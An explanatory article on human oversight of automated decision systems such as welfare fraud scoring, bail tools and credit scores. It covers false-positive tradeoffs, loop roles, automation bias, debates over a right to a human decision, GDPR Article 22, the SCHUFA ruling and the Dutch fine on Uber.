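# Human oversight of automated decision systems: what it requires in practice and when it scales

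## How automated decisions are made and where people take part

Human oversight of automated decision systems means that people supervise these systems, correct their outputs and can stop them. An automated decision system is software that produces a decision, a score or a recommendation about a person or a case. Banks use them to judge loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to read scans, and welfare offices to check claims. Some outputs are wrong or unfair, and lawmakers have often responded by requiring a human somewhere in the process. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a series of failures and concludes that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.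 Whether oversight works depends largely on where in the process the person is involved and what they can change at that point.

### One claim, from form to decision

The running example is an invented benefits agency that handles 1,000,000 claims a year. A cleaner with two part-time employers applies for help with the rent. Her form, her earnings record from the tax office and her earlier claims go into the agency's system. A statistical model that the agency fitted to past claims with known outcomes gives her claim a score of 0.42. If the model is well calibrated, about 42 of every 100 claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent.

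The score has no effect on its own. Officials have also set a threshold of 0.30, above which the system takes or recommends an action. Claims below 0.30 go straight to payment. The cleaner's claim scored 0.42, so the system flags it, although a score of 0.42 means she is more likely honest than not. What happens after a flag is a separate choice. The system can hold the money and send the file to a caseworker, who investigates and then pays or refuses, or it can send the refusal letter itself.

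The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real system of this kind for advances, which are payments to support new Universal Credit claimants until their first regular payment arrives. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the system uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025, so the invented agency is about the right size.

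### False positives and false negatives

The agency's system gives the wrong output in 10% of claims, which makes 100,000 errors a year. Suppose that 100,000 of the million claims are fraudulent, a high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. The errors might then fall like this:

| | System flags the claim | System clears the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 60,000 (correct) | 40,000 (false negatives) | 100,000 |
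| Honest claims | 60,000 (false positives) | 840,000 (correct) | 900,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 880,000 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is a wrongful action against someone, in this case flagging an honest claimant. A false negative is a failure to act when action was warranted, in this case clearing a fraudulent claim. The system's overall error rate is 10%, but half of the people it flags are honest. A system that flagged nobody would also have an error rate of 10%, because it would pay all 100,000 fraudulent claims. The overall rate is therefore of little use unless it is split into false positives and false negatives.

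Moving the threshold changes the split. In the next table the model and the claims stay the same, and only the threshold differs.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Fraudulent claims caught | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 230,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 20,000 | 170,000 |
| 0.30 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.50 | 45,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 70,000 | 85,000 |

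Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 catches another 20,000 fraudulent claims but puts another 90,000 honest people under suspicion. Raising it to 0.50 spares 45,000 honest people, including the cleaner, but misses another 30,000 fraudulent claims. The agency would need a better model or better data to reduce both errors at once. The highest threshold produces the fewest total errors, but it isn't necessarily the right one, because the two errors harm different people in different ways and weighing those harms is a value judgment.

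The harm also depends on what happens after the system flags a claim. In DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the median claimant whom the model flagged and an employee then approved got the money one day after asking for it, while the median claimant whom no fraud check had stopped got it the same day. If the invented agency lets its system refuse claims outright, a false positive leaves the cleaner without her rent money until she wins an appeal.

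### Where people take part

People take part in this process at five points. Before any claim arrives, officials choose the goal (such as finding fraud rather than people the agency underpays) and set the threshold. A caseworker may have to approve or refuse each flagged claim. A supervisor may watch the flow of claims and pull cases out if, for example, flags have doubled since the morning. After a refusal, an official or a tribunal may hear the claimant's appeal. Somebody may also have the power to switch the system off at any time. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says staff should be able to use it without fear of reprisal.

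Engineers and lawyers usually sort these roles by where the person sits relative to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system and steps in when needed. A person over the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results without handling individual cases.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate, since no decision comes out without that person's contribution, and a person on the loop to a switch, since that person can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose one agency sends a refusal letter only after a caseworker clicks "approve", while another sends it after 48 hours unless a caseworker blocks it. The two caseworkers' screens could look almost identical, but if the caseworker is off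 sick, the first agency sends no letter and the second sends it anyway.

"Over the loop" has a less settled meaning. Baum and Laux place both periodic review of logs and the setting of limits in advance on the loop. In their account, periodic review differs from live watching only in its delay, whereas setting limits in advance is a different kind of control because it shapes which decisions the system may make at all. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses "over" and "on" as synonyms. A separate term is still useful for people who shape thousands of decisions without seeing any of them. One of the PDPC's examples involves such people. Suade Labs, which sells software for financial regulation, found that its customers disagreed about whether false positives or false negatives were worse,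 so it has people tune the model to each customer's preference, which is the same kind of choice as the agency's choice of threshold.

Appeals fit none of the three positions well, because the claimant rather than the overseer starts the process, usually after the decision has taken effect. Someone on the loop or over it can have the power to stop the system, but the person handling a single file seldom does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist overrides one faulty output by replacing it with a different decision, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for a whole group of conditions.

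*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the image of a loop, which it traces to robot control, where a sensor reports the effect of each movement back to the controller. Decision systems normally have no such return path. If the agency refuses the cleaner and she gives up, it never learns that she was honest, and if it pays a fraudster, the payment looks like any other. The objection is sound, and in practice it means that an agency that wants feedback has to collect it. DWP sends employees a random sample of the requests that its model scored as low risk, partly to find out how many fraudulent ones the model misses.

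### How decision support turns into automation

In decision support, a system informs a person who makes the decision. A solely automated decision takes effect with no meaningful human involvement. The invented agency uses both. The 880,000 claims that its system pays without anyone opening them are solely automated decisions. The 120,000 flagged claims count as decision support as long as caseworkers really decide them.

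Suppose a caseworker has forty files to clear by evening, each labelled "high risk" at the top, and signs whatever the screen recommends. If every caseworker does this, the agency refuses 120,000 claims, 60,000 of them honest, just as it would with no caseworkers. Baum and Laux would still place these caseworkers in the loop, since every refusal needs a signature, but would not count signing as oversight. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation" and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were running alone. How much human involvement the law requires is a separate question. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) argues that existing legal definitions fit poorly with the many public systems that assist officials without replacing them.

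Two of EDPS's cases show different ways this result can come about. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In Poland, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

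The Polish case is the stronger evidence. Officers may often agree with a tool because they defer to it or because it is often right, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which. One also needs to know how often the tool is wrong. In the invented agency, half of the flags are wrong, so careful caseworkers with good information would clear about 60,000 of the 120,000 flagged claims. If the records showed only 2,000 cleared, the caseworkers would be approving flags without judging for themselves whether they were right.

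DWP tries to prevent the problem by withholding the recommendation. The employee who handles a flagged advance does not see the risk score, does not learn that the model chose the case, and receives control cases mixed in with the flagged ones. But the employee does know that somebody thought the request worth checking, which may itself be a hint.

### Rules and language models

None of this requires machine learning. An agency can write a rule by hand that flags any claim where declared income and tax records differ by more than £500. Moving this £500 threshold trades false positives for false negatives, as before. According to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, DWP also uses data-matching tools to look for discrepancies between its own records and those of other government bodies. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with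 the income that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often produced a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to EDPS, targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many notices went out without proper review.

A language model, software that generates text, can read the cleaner's whole file, including letters, payslips and case notes, and write a decision with reasons. It may not produce a score, but something still acts as a threshold, often an instruction such as "refuse only where the evidence is clear". Changing that wording can shift the balance between the two errors without anyone having counted them.

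Some of these models also act as agents, carrying out steps as well as proposing them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An agent can estimate that the cleaner's claim is fraudulent, recommend refusal, decide to refuse it and send the letter in a single run, so the agency has to choose deliberately where a person takes part. Programmers who use agents face the same problem. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of instructions for such agents and found a human approval step in 36% of them, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial or visible to outsiders. The paper recommends putting the check at the irreversible step, because people trust a plausible-looking plan too easily. For the agency, that step is sending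 the refusal letter. However, the collection shows only how people set up agents, not how well their checks work.

### What oversight is for

The most familiar purpose of oversight is to catch errors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The caseworkers in the invented agency can do only part of this. They see only flagged claims, so they can clear honest people who were wrongly flagged, but they cannot catch the 40,000 false negatives among the 880,000 claims that nobody opens. An agency also should not rely on reviewers to make up for a bad system. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent correction to work properly is not ready for use.

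Oversight can also help prevent discrimination, but a reviewer who sees only one file is poorly placed to detect it, because the evidence is in the totals. DWP found that its model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, while the flags were correct about equally often. Honest non-UK nationals were therefore roughly twice as likely to face the extra check. The figures were worse for people aged 55 to 65, whom the model flagged 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, although the flags were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP judged the overall concern minimal and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it. A watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK later examined the model and concluded that nationality is not among the risk factors (IMA, 2026). If so, the nationality gap arises from other features of the claims, and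 checking the list of inputs would not have revealed it.

A third purpose is to treat people as individuals. The cleaner's score describes claims like hers. It cannot reflect that one of her employers reports wages a month late, which a caseworker could learn with a phone call. Many people would say she is owed this hearing even if such reviews left the agency's total errors unchanged. A random audit of decisions is useful for finding faults in the system, but it gives her nothing unless her file is in the sample.

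Finally, oversight is supposed to ensure that someone can give reasons for the refusal and take responsibility for it. But a human operator can end up taking the blame for a system's failure. EDPS calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", a phrase it borrows from the researcher Madeleine Elish, after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. The caseworker with forty files to clear by evening could easily become one. Her name is on the refusals, but the cleaner's file doesn't mention the officials who set the threshold at 0.30 and decided how many files she should get through in a day.

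## Whether a system should advise or decide

The invented agency lets its system pay most claims and leaves the flagged ones to caseworkers. It could instead let the system send refusals too, or have a caseworker open every file. Debates about whether a system should advise or decide are mostly about refusals, since claimants who are paid rarely demand a hearing.

### The case for a person who decides

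One objection to automated refusals is that a rule built from past cases cannot account for what is new in the current one. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the ideal behind this objection individual justice, which requires officials to assess each case on its own merits, "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases". A statistical model can only generalise from previous cases, and Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal.

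The cleaner's declared income doesn't match her tax record because her employer reports wages late. The model raises her score because mismatches often went with fraud in past claims, and it has no input for late reporting by employers. Geddes (2022) makes a similar complaint about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, arguing that judges have traditionally earned their authority by looking closely at the individual, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population.

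The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave a more practical reason in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Legislators write rules in general terms and rarely pay for enough staff to apply them fully, so these workers constantly decide how a rule fits the person in front of them. Lipsky thought they sometimes did this badly, falling back on routines and stereotypes under pressure.

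In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis found that when computers took over the work of handling Dutch student grants and traffic fines, this discretion moved to the people who design the software. Designers decide in advance how a rule applies to everybody, without ever meeting a claimant.

A person can also give reasons for a decision and answer for them. A letter telling the cleaner only that she scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.30 doesn't show her what to dispute. If a caseworker writes that her March wages don't match her tax record, she can send a payslip, and the caseworker has to accept it or explain why not.

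Finally, many predictions about individuals may be too weak to act on. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this argument about systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide about that person based on the prediction. In their college admissions example, a model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades fits this definition, but a test-score cutoff and a model that imitates past admissions officers do not. They collected 47 real examples from 387 documents and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection.

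The researchers found seven recurring flaws, with at least partial evidence of each in all eight systems. Some flaws concern the data. Developers of the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. Courts there will therefore jail people whom the tool wrongly rates as dangerous. Other flaws arise because people's futures are hard to predict, since much of what happens to them depends on events that are not yet in any record.

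A tool may also be less accurate on new cases than its developer advertises. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, said its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. An outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

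Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. Their conclusion goes well beyond whether a system should advise or decide. Epic's tool only alerted clinicians, but that didn't make its alerts more accurate. If a prediction is barely better than chance, it is often sensible to stop showing it to anyone. The agency's fraud score is slightly different because it estimates whether the present claim is fraudulent, which an investigator can sometimes establish. But the agency still has to ask whether its records accurately reflect the fraud that occurred.

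### The case for letting the system decide

When psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas, the formulas have generally predicted more accurately. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as success on parole or in training. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of this research and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies.

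Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a simple formula, which puts a few sensible predictors on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights, often beats an expert's overall judgment. Experts tend to know which facts matter but are worse at combining them consistently.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The cleaner's slow employer is the same kind of exception. But people find exceptions too often. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites several studies with similar results, including one in which a risk tool became less accurate overall when probation officers adjusted its ratings.

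Some comparisons show little advantage for the formula. An earlier experiment found that laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, but algorithms predicted better than people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Caseworkers and judges usually lack this feedback too, because they seldom find out what happened to the people they turned down.

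The best-known study of the question, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), concerns bail in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The team used the city's records to train a model to predict which defendants would cause trouble if released, and asked what would have happened if courts had jailed the defendants it ranked as riskiest.

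Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that never reached the file, in which case the people in jail were more dangerous than their records suggest. But courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The team therefore started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct is on record. The model then picked more of these people to jail until the total share jailed matched a strict judge's. Comparing the conduct of those still free with that of the people strict judges released shows whether the model or the judges chose better.

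In one simulation that covered all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues found that courts using a model to decide whom to jail could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. They also found that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

"Crime" in these figures includes failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. The gains depend on the model making the decision, since a judge who only sees its score may ignore it. The model is also limited to the options already available.

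Wang and colleagues make this last point against earlier work by Kleinberg and others, which compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem of this kind. Bail isn't one, because setting it higher can itself make reoffending more likely. A court might also prevent more missed hearings by sending reminders than by ranking defendants' risk more accurately. Still, the judge has to decide tonight whether to jail or release the defendant, and the bail study is good evidence that judges often jail the wrong people.

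Human decisions also vary with the person who makes them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, points to research in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from one day to the next. Huq treats American sentencing as a natural experiment. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which had worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Huq concedes that different sentences aren't necessarily wrong, but it is hard to defend giving a defendant a longer sentence because of which judge was assigned the case.

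Waiting harms people too, and a claimant who needs help with this month's rent may get little from an excellent decision months later. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that Nevada officials planned to use generative AI to cut the time for rulings on contested unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool recommends a ruling based on the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee then reviews and signs it. But a referee cannot reread the evidence in five minutes, so much of the time saved would come from giving up the referee's independent judgment.

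### Doubts about a right to a human decision

European law gives people a limited right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and American courts have moved tentatively in the same direction. Huq, a law professor in Chicago, thinks such a right is a mistake. People design every system and choose its data, so in his view the right can only mean that a person reviews an individual case after the machine has classified it. He considers several justifications for the right and finds each inadequate.

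Dignity may be a reason to let a system decide. A claimant who has to explain her debts to a tired official who may dislike her could prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. Officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, while an algorithm's designers have at least built their reasons into it beforehand. But that is less helpful to a cleaner who wants to know why her own claim failed.

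Huq's more important argument is that human review would introduce errors as well as correct them. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, until one conscientious official looked into it. If everyone had access to such an official, Huq argues, undeserving claimants would ask for review too. Reviewers cannot easily tell them from deserving claimants, so they would also reverse some correct decisions.

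Whether he is right depends on how many of the system's decisions were wrong to begin with. Assume that the agency's caseworkers clear 70% of the honest people whom the system flags and 20% of the fraudulent ones. The last column gives the number of flagged claims that end in a wrong decision, either because an honest person is refused or because a fraudulent claim is paid.

| Wrong flags, out of 120,000 | Honest people cleared | Fraudulent claims cleared | Errors without review | Errors with review |
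|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (50%) | 42,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 12,000 (10%) | 8,400 | 21,600 | 12,000 | 25,200 |

The same caseworkers halve the errors of a poor system but more than double those of a good one. If reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong flags and reverse a share *m* of the right ones, review reduces total errors only when the share of flags that are wrong exceeds *m*/(*c* + *m*). Here that is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Half of the agency's flags are wrong, so it should keep having caseworkers review them. Even if fewer than 22% were wrong, the agency might still want the review if it thinks refusing an honest tenant is much worse than paying a fraudster.

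Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system with sound data that meets good professional standards. Audits and better data can correct an error for everyone, not just for the person whose case is reviewed. But in 2020 he thought machines were unsuited to deciding questions of cause or anything with an ethical element. That boundary has become harder to draw now that a tool like Nevada's can take in arguments from both sides and propose a ruling.

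Other legal scholars disagree about what should follow. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, but wants the law to foster human agency in ways other than keeping people in the loop. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement, because decisions about people also involve emotional and moral considerations. They are right that the flaws of judges in New York prove nothing about the system a particular agency has bought. To compare that system with its staff, the agency would have to test both on the same claims.

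### Giving equivalent cases the same answer

Consistency is one of the best arguments for automation, and it is strongest for older systems that apply a fixed formula, because the same numbers always produce the same score. A language model may answer differently when someone runs the same file twice or when the claimant describes the same facts in other words.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting instruction. The questions come in 136 families of four versions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly on all four attempts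 at each version.

Some drop is inevitable because sixteen correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. If a model failed 3% of the time at random, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from questions it got wrong only on some attempts. In most families where one of the better models made a mistake, it got only one version wrong.

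A model that assesses benefits claims can fail in two ways. It may consistently misread a certain phrasing, so that a cleaner is refused because of how she worded her letter while a neighbour in the same circumstances gets paid. It may also give different results for the same file, so that she is refused but might have been approved on another run. The agency can detect the second problem by running the file several times, but to detect the first it would have to submit reworded versions of the same claim.

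The numbers don't carry over to claims, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Models should make fewer errors on typed letters than on photographed payslips. The study also didn't have people answer the same question repeatedly, so we can't tell from it whether caseworkers are more consistent than the models, and given what is known about judges, they may well not be.

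### Responsibility without control

The argument that a person can answer for a decision also needs testing, because that person may be blamed for a failure they had no real power to prevent. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" and argues that blaming them also protects the machine's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion focused on their serious mistakes, with less attention to the decisions that had left them to supervise an automated aircraft for hours and then take control when its sensors failed.

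The caseworker with forty files to clear by evening has more time than the pilots did, though perhaps not much more control. She can answer for a refusal only if she can see the evidence, has time to read it, and can disagree without getting into trouble. Otherwise, her signature makes accountability worse than it would be under full automation, because senior officials can blame her. If the system sent the refusal letter by itself, they would have to defend the threshold they chose.

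When a decision is automated, the officials responsible may not answer for errors in time to prevent serious harm. Wang and colleagues recount how a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, introduced in 2013, wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, many of them because of incorrect data they had no way to challenge. The prime minister and the whole cabinet eventually resigned, but by then some families owed the state hundreds of thousands of euros.

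### Which decisions suit which arrangement

Neither side has an argument that covers every decision, and the agency makes several kinds.

| Decision | Can the agency undo a mistake? | Can it check the right answer? | Do facts outside the data matter? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a low-risk claim | Partly, by recovering the money | Yes, by investigating a sample | Seldom | System |
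| Refuse a claim from outside the area | Yes, if it corrects the address quickly | Yes | Seldom | System, with an easy correction |
| Refuse a claim for suspected fraud | Not if the claimant loses her home | Sometimes | Often | Person |
| Cancel a debt because of hardship | Partly | No, since officials must weigh competing claims | Nearly always | Person |

Being able to reverse a decision matters most when the organization would find out that it was wrong. A bank can let software block a suspicious card payment because the customer will call within the hour and the bank can lift the block. But someone who doesn't understand a refusal letter may never call, so the agency that sent it may not learn of its mistake.

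The case for letting the system decide is stronger when the answer can be checked, because the agency can then measure whether the system or a person makes fewer errors. Sometimes the decision itself prevents the check. In bail cases, for example, jailing a defendant makes it impossible to learn what he would have done if released. The agency has a milder form of this problem and can reduce it by investigating some of its refusals afterwards.

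High stakes make every error more harmful, which complicates the common argument that they call for a human. If a system makes half as many mistakes as a judge about who is dangerous, insisting on the judge means jailing more harmless people. High stakes do justify requiring better proof that the system is more accurate, and an official with the power to correct it. Speed favours the system when a person would be too late, as with the card payment, but it is a weaker argument when the hurry comes from a staffing target.

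How often decisions depend on facts outside the data can change over time. The agency could add a question to its form asking whether an employer reports wages late, and check the answers against its tax records. If enough claimants say yes, the next model can account for late reporting. The cleaner then won't need a caseworker to ring her about it, though she will still need one for anything the form doesn't ask about.

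## What the law counts as human involvement

Suppose the caseworker with forty files opens the cleaner's claim, sees a score of 0.42 under the label "high risk", and approves the refusal ten seconds later without opening the payslips. The agency would not have sent the refusal letter without her click, so in one sense a person made the decision. Whether her approval counts as human involvement under the law, and what follows if it doesn't, depends on where the agency is. In the European Union, the refusal may be illegal. In the United Kingdom, it is usually still legal, but the cleaner can demand that a person review it properly.

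### The test in GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), divided this rule into three conditions, all of which must be met for the article to apply.

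The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only if there is a decision, a term the regulation doesn't define. The CJEU reads it broadly enough to include a calculated score. The regulation's preamble gives two clearer examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a decision can meet this condition even if a person handled the file, because human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The caseworker may have the authority, but she considered only one number. On this reading, the agency's refusal is solely automated, and her click doesn't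 take it outside Article 22. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are a good indication of how a regulator would treat the case.

Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing help with the rent clearly does, since it settles what the cleaner can claim from the state, and so does granting it. The wording of Article 22 doesn't limit it to decisions that go against the person, so the 880,000 claims that the agency's system pays by itself also need a legal justification, even if few of those claimants would ever ask for one.

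When all three conditions hold, the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition. The cleaner doesn't have to object first. An organisation can escape the prohibition in only three ways:

- It needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A bank might rely on the contract exception, but the agency has no contract with the cleaner, and her consent would hardly be free when she needs the money for rent. In practice, the agency needs a statute. The preamble includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a statute may authorise. But the CJEU held that such a statute must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures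 that minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, which an organisation can use in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

If a person really decides the case before the letter goes out, Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise, the cleaner can ask for a person to intervene afterwards, but by then she may have missed a rent payment.

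The distinction also affects what the cleaner can find out. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. An agency that counts the caseworker's click as a human decision can argue that it does not have to tell the cleaner any of this. This gives the agency a reason to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer never changes a decision.

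### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's judgment arose from this kind of argument, made by SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions and it made none itself.

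OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She then went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered yes. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A score with that much influence affects the applicant significantly, and the decision has in effect been made before a bank employee sees it. No person takes part in calculating the score, so the decision counts as solely automated regardless of what the employee does later.

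The court was also worried about a gap in the law that would let two organisations divide a decision between them so that neither had to explain it. If only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling allows credit scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law supplied one, since the relevant statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. Governments cannot give blanket permission either, because the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, including those on accuracy and on having a lawful basis for using the data.

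The cleaner's lawyer would have to extend the ruling a little, because it dealt with a gap between two organisations, and here the agency calculates its own scores and has all the information it needs to explain them. But the court's main reason, that the score plays a determining role, seems to apply just as well when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision.

The CJEU gave no figure for "strongly". Suppose again that caseworkers cleared only 2,000 of the 120,000 flagged claims and refused the other 98%. That sounds like "almost all cases". If they had cleared half, the score would have worked more like a reason to open the file. If they had refused 80%, a court could decide either way, and it might ask how often the system had been right.

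This gives the lawyer two possible arguments, and the agency holds the evidence for both. She can argue that the caseworker's review was a token gesture. The best evidence for this is a log showing how long the file was open and which documents the caseworker read. Or she can argue that the score determined the outcome regardless of what the caseworker did, but for that she needs figures on thousands of other claims.

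### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far concerns a process that, according to the Dutch regulator, had no human involvement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while locked out.

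Some of the fraud signals required interpretation. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), reports that the systems looked for unnecessary detours that inflated fares and for drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them. A closed road can also cause a detour, and a dispatcher might have learned of the closure by phoning the driver.

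The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator took over the investigation. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator classed the deactivations as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

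Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it shows little about how many drivers the software locked out overall. The regulator had not published a total or the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) appeared in August.

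The law caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion and Uber's was a little under half of that. According to the EDPB's October summary, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

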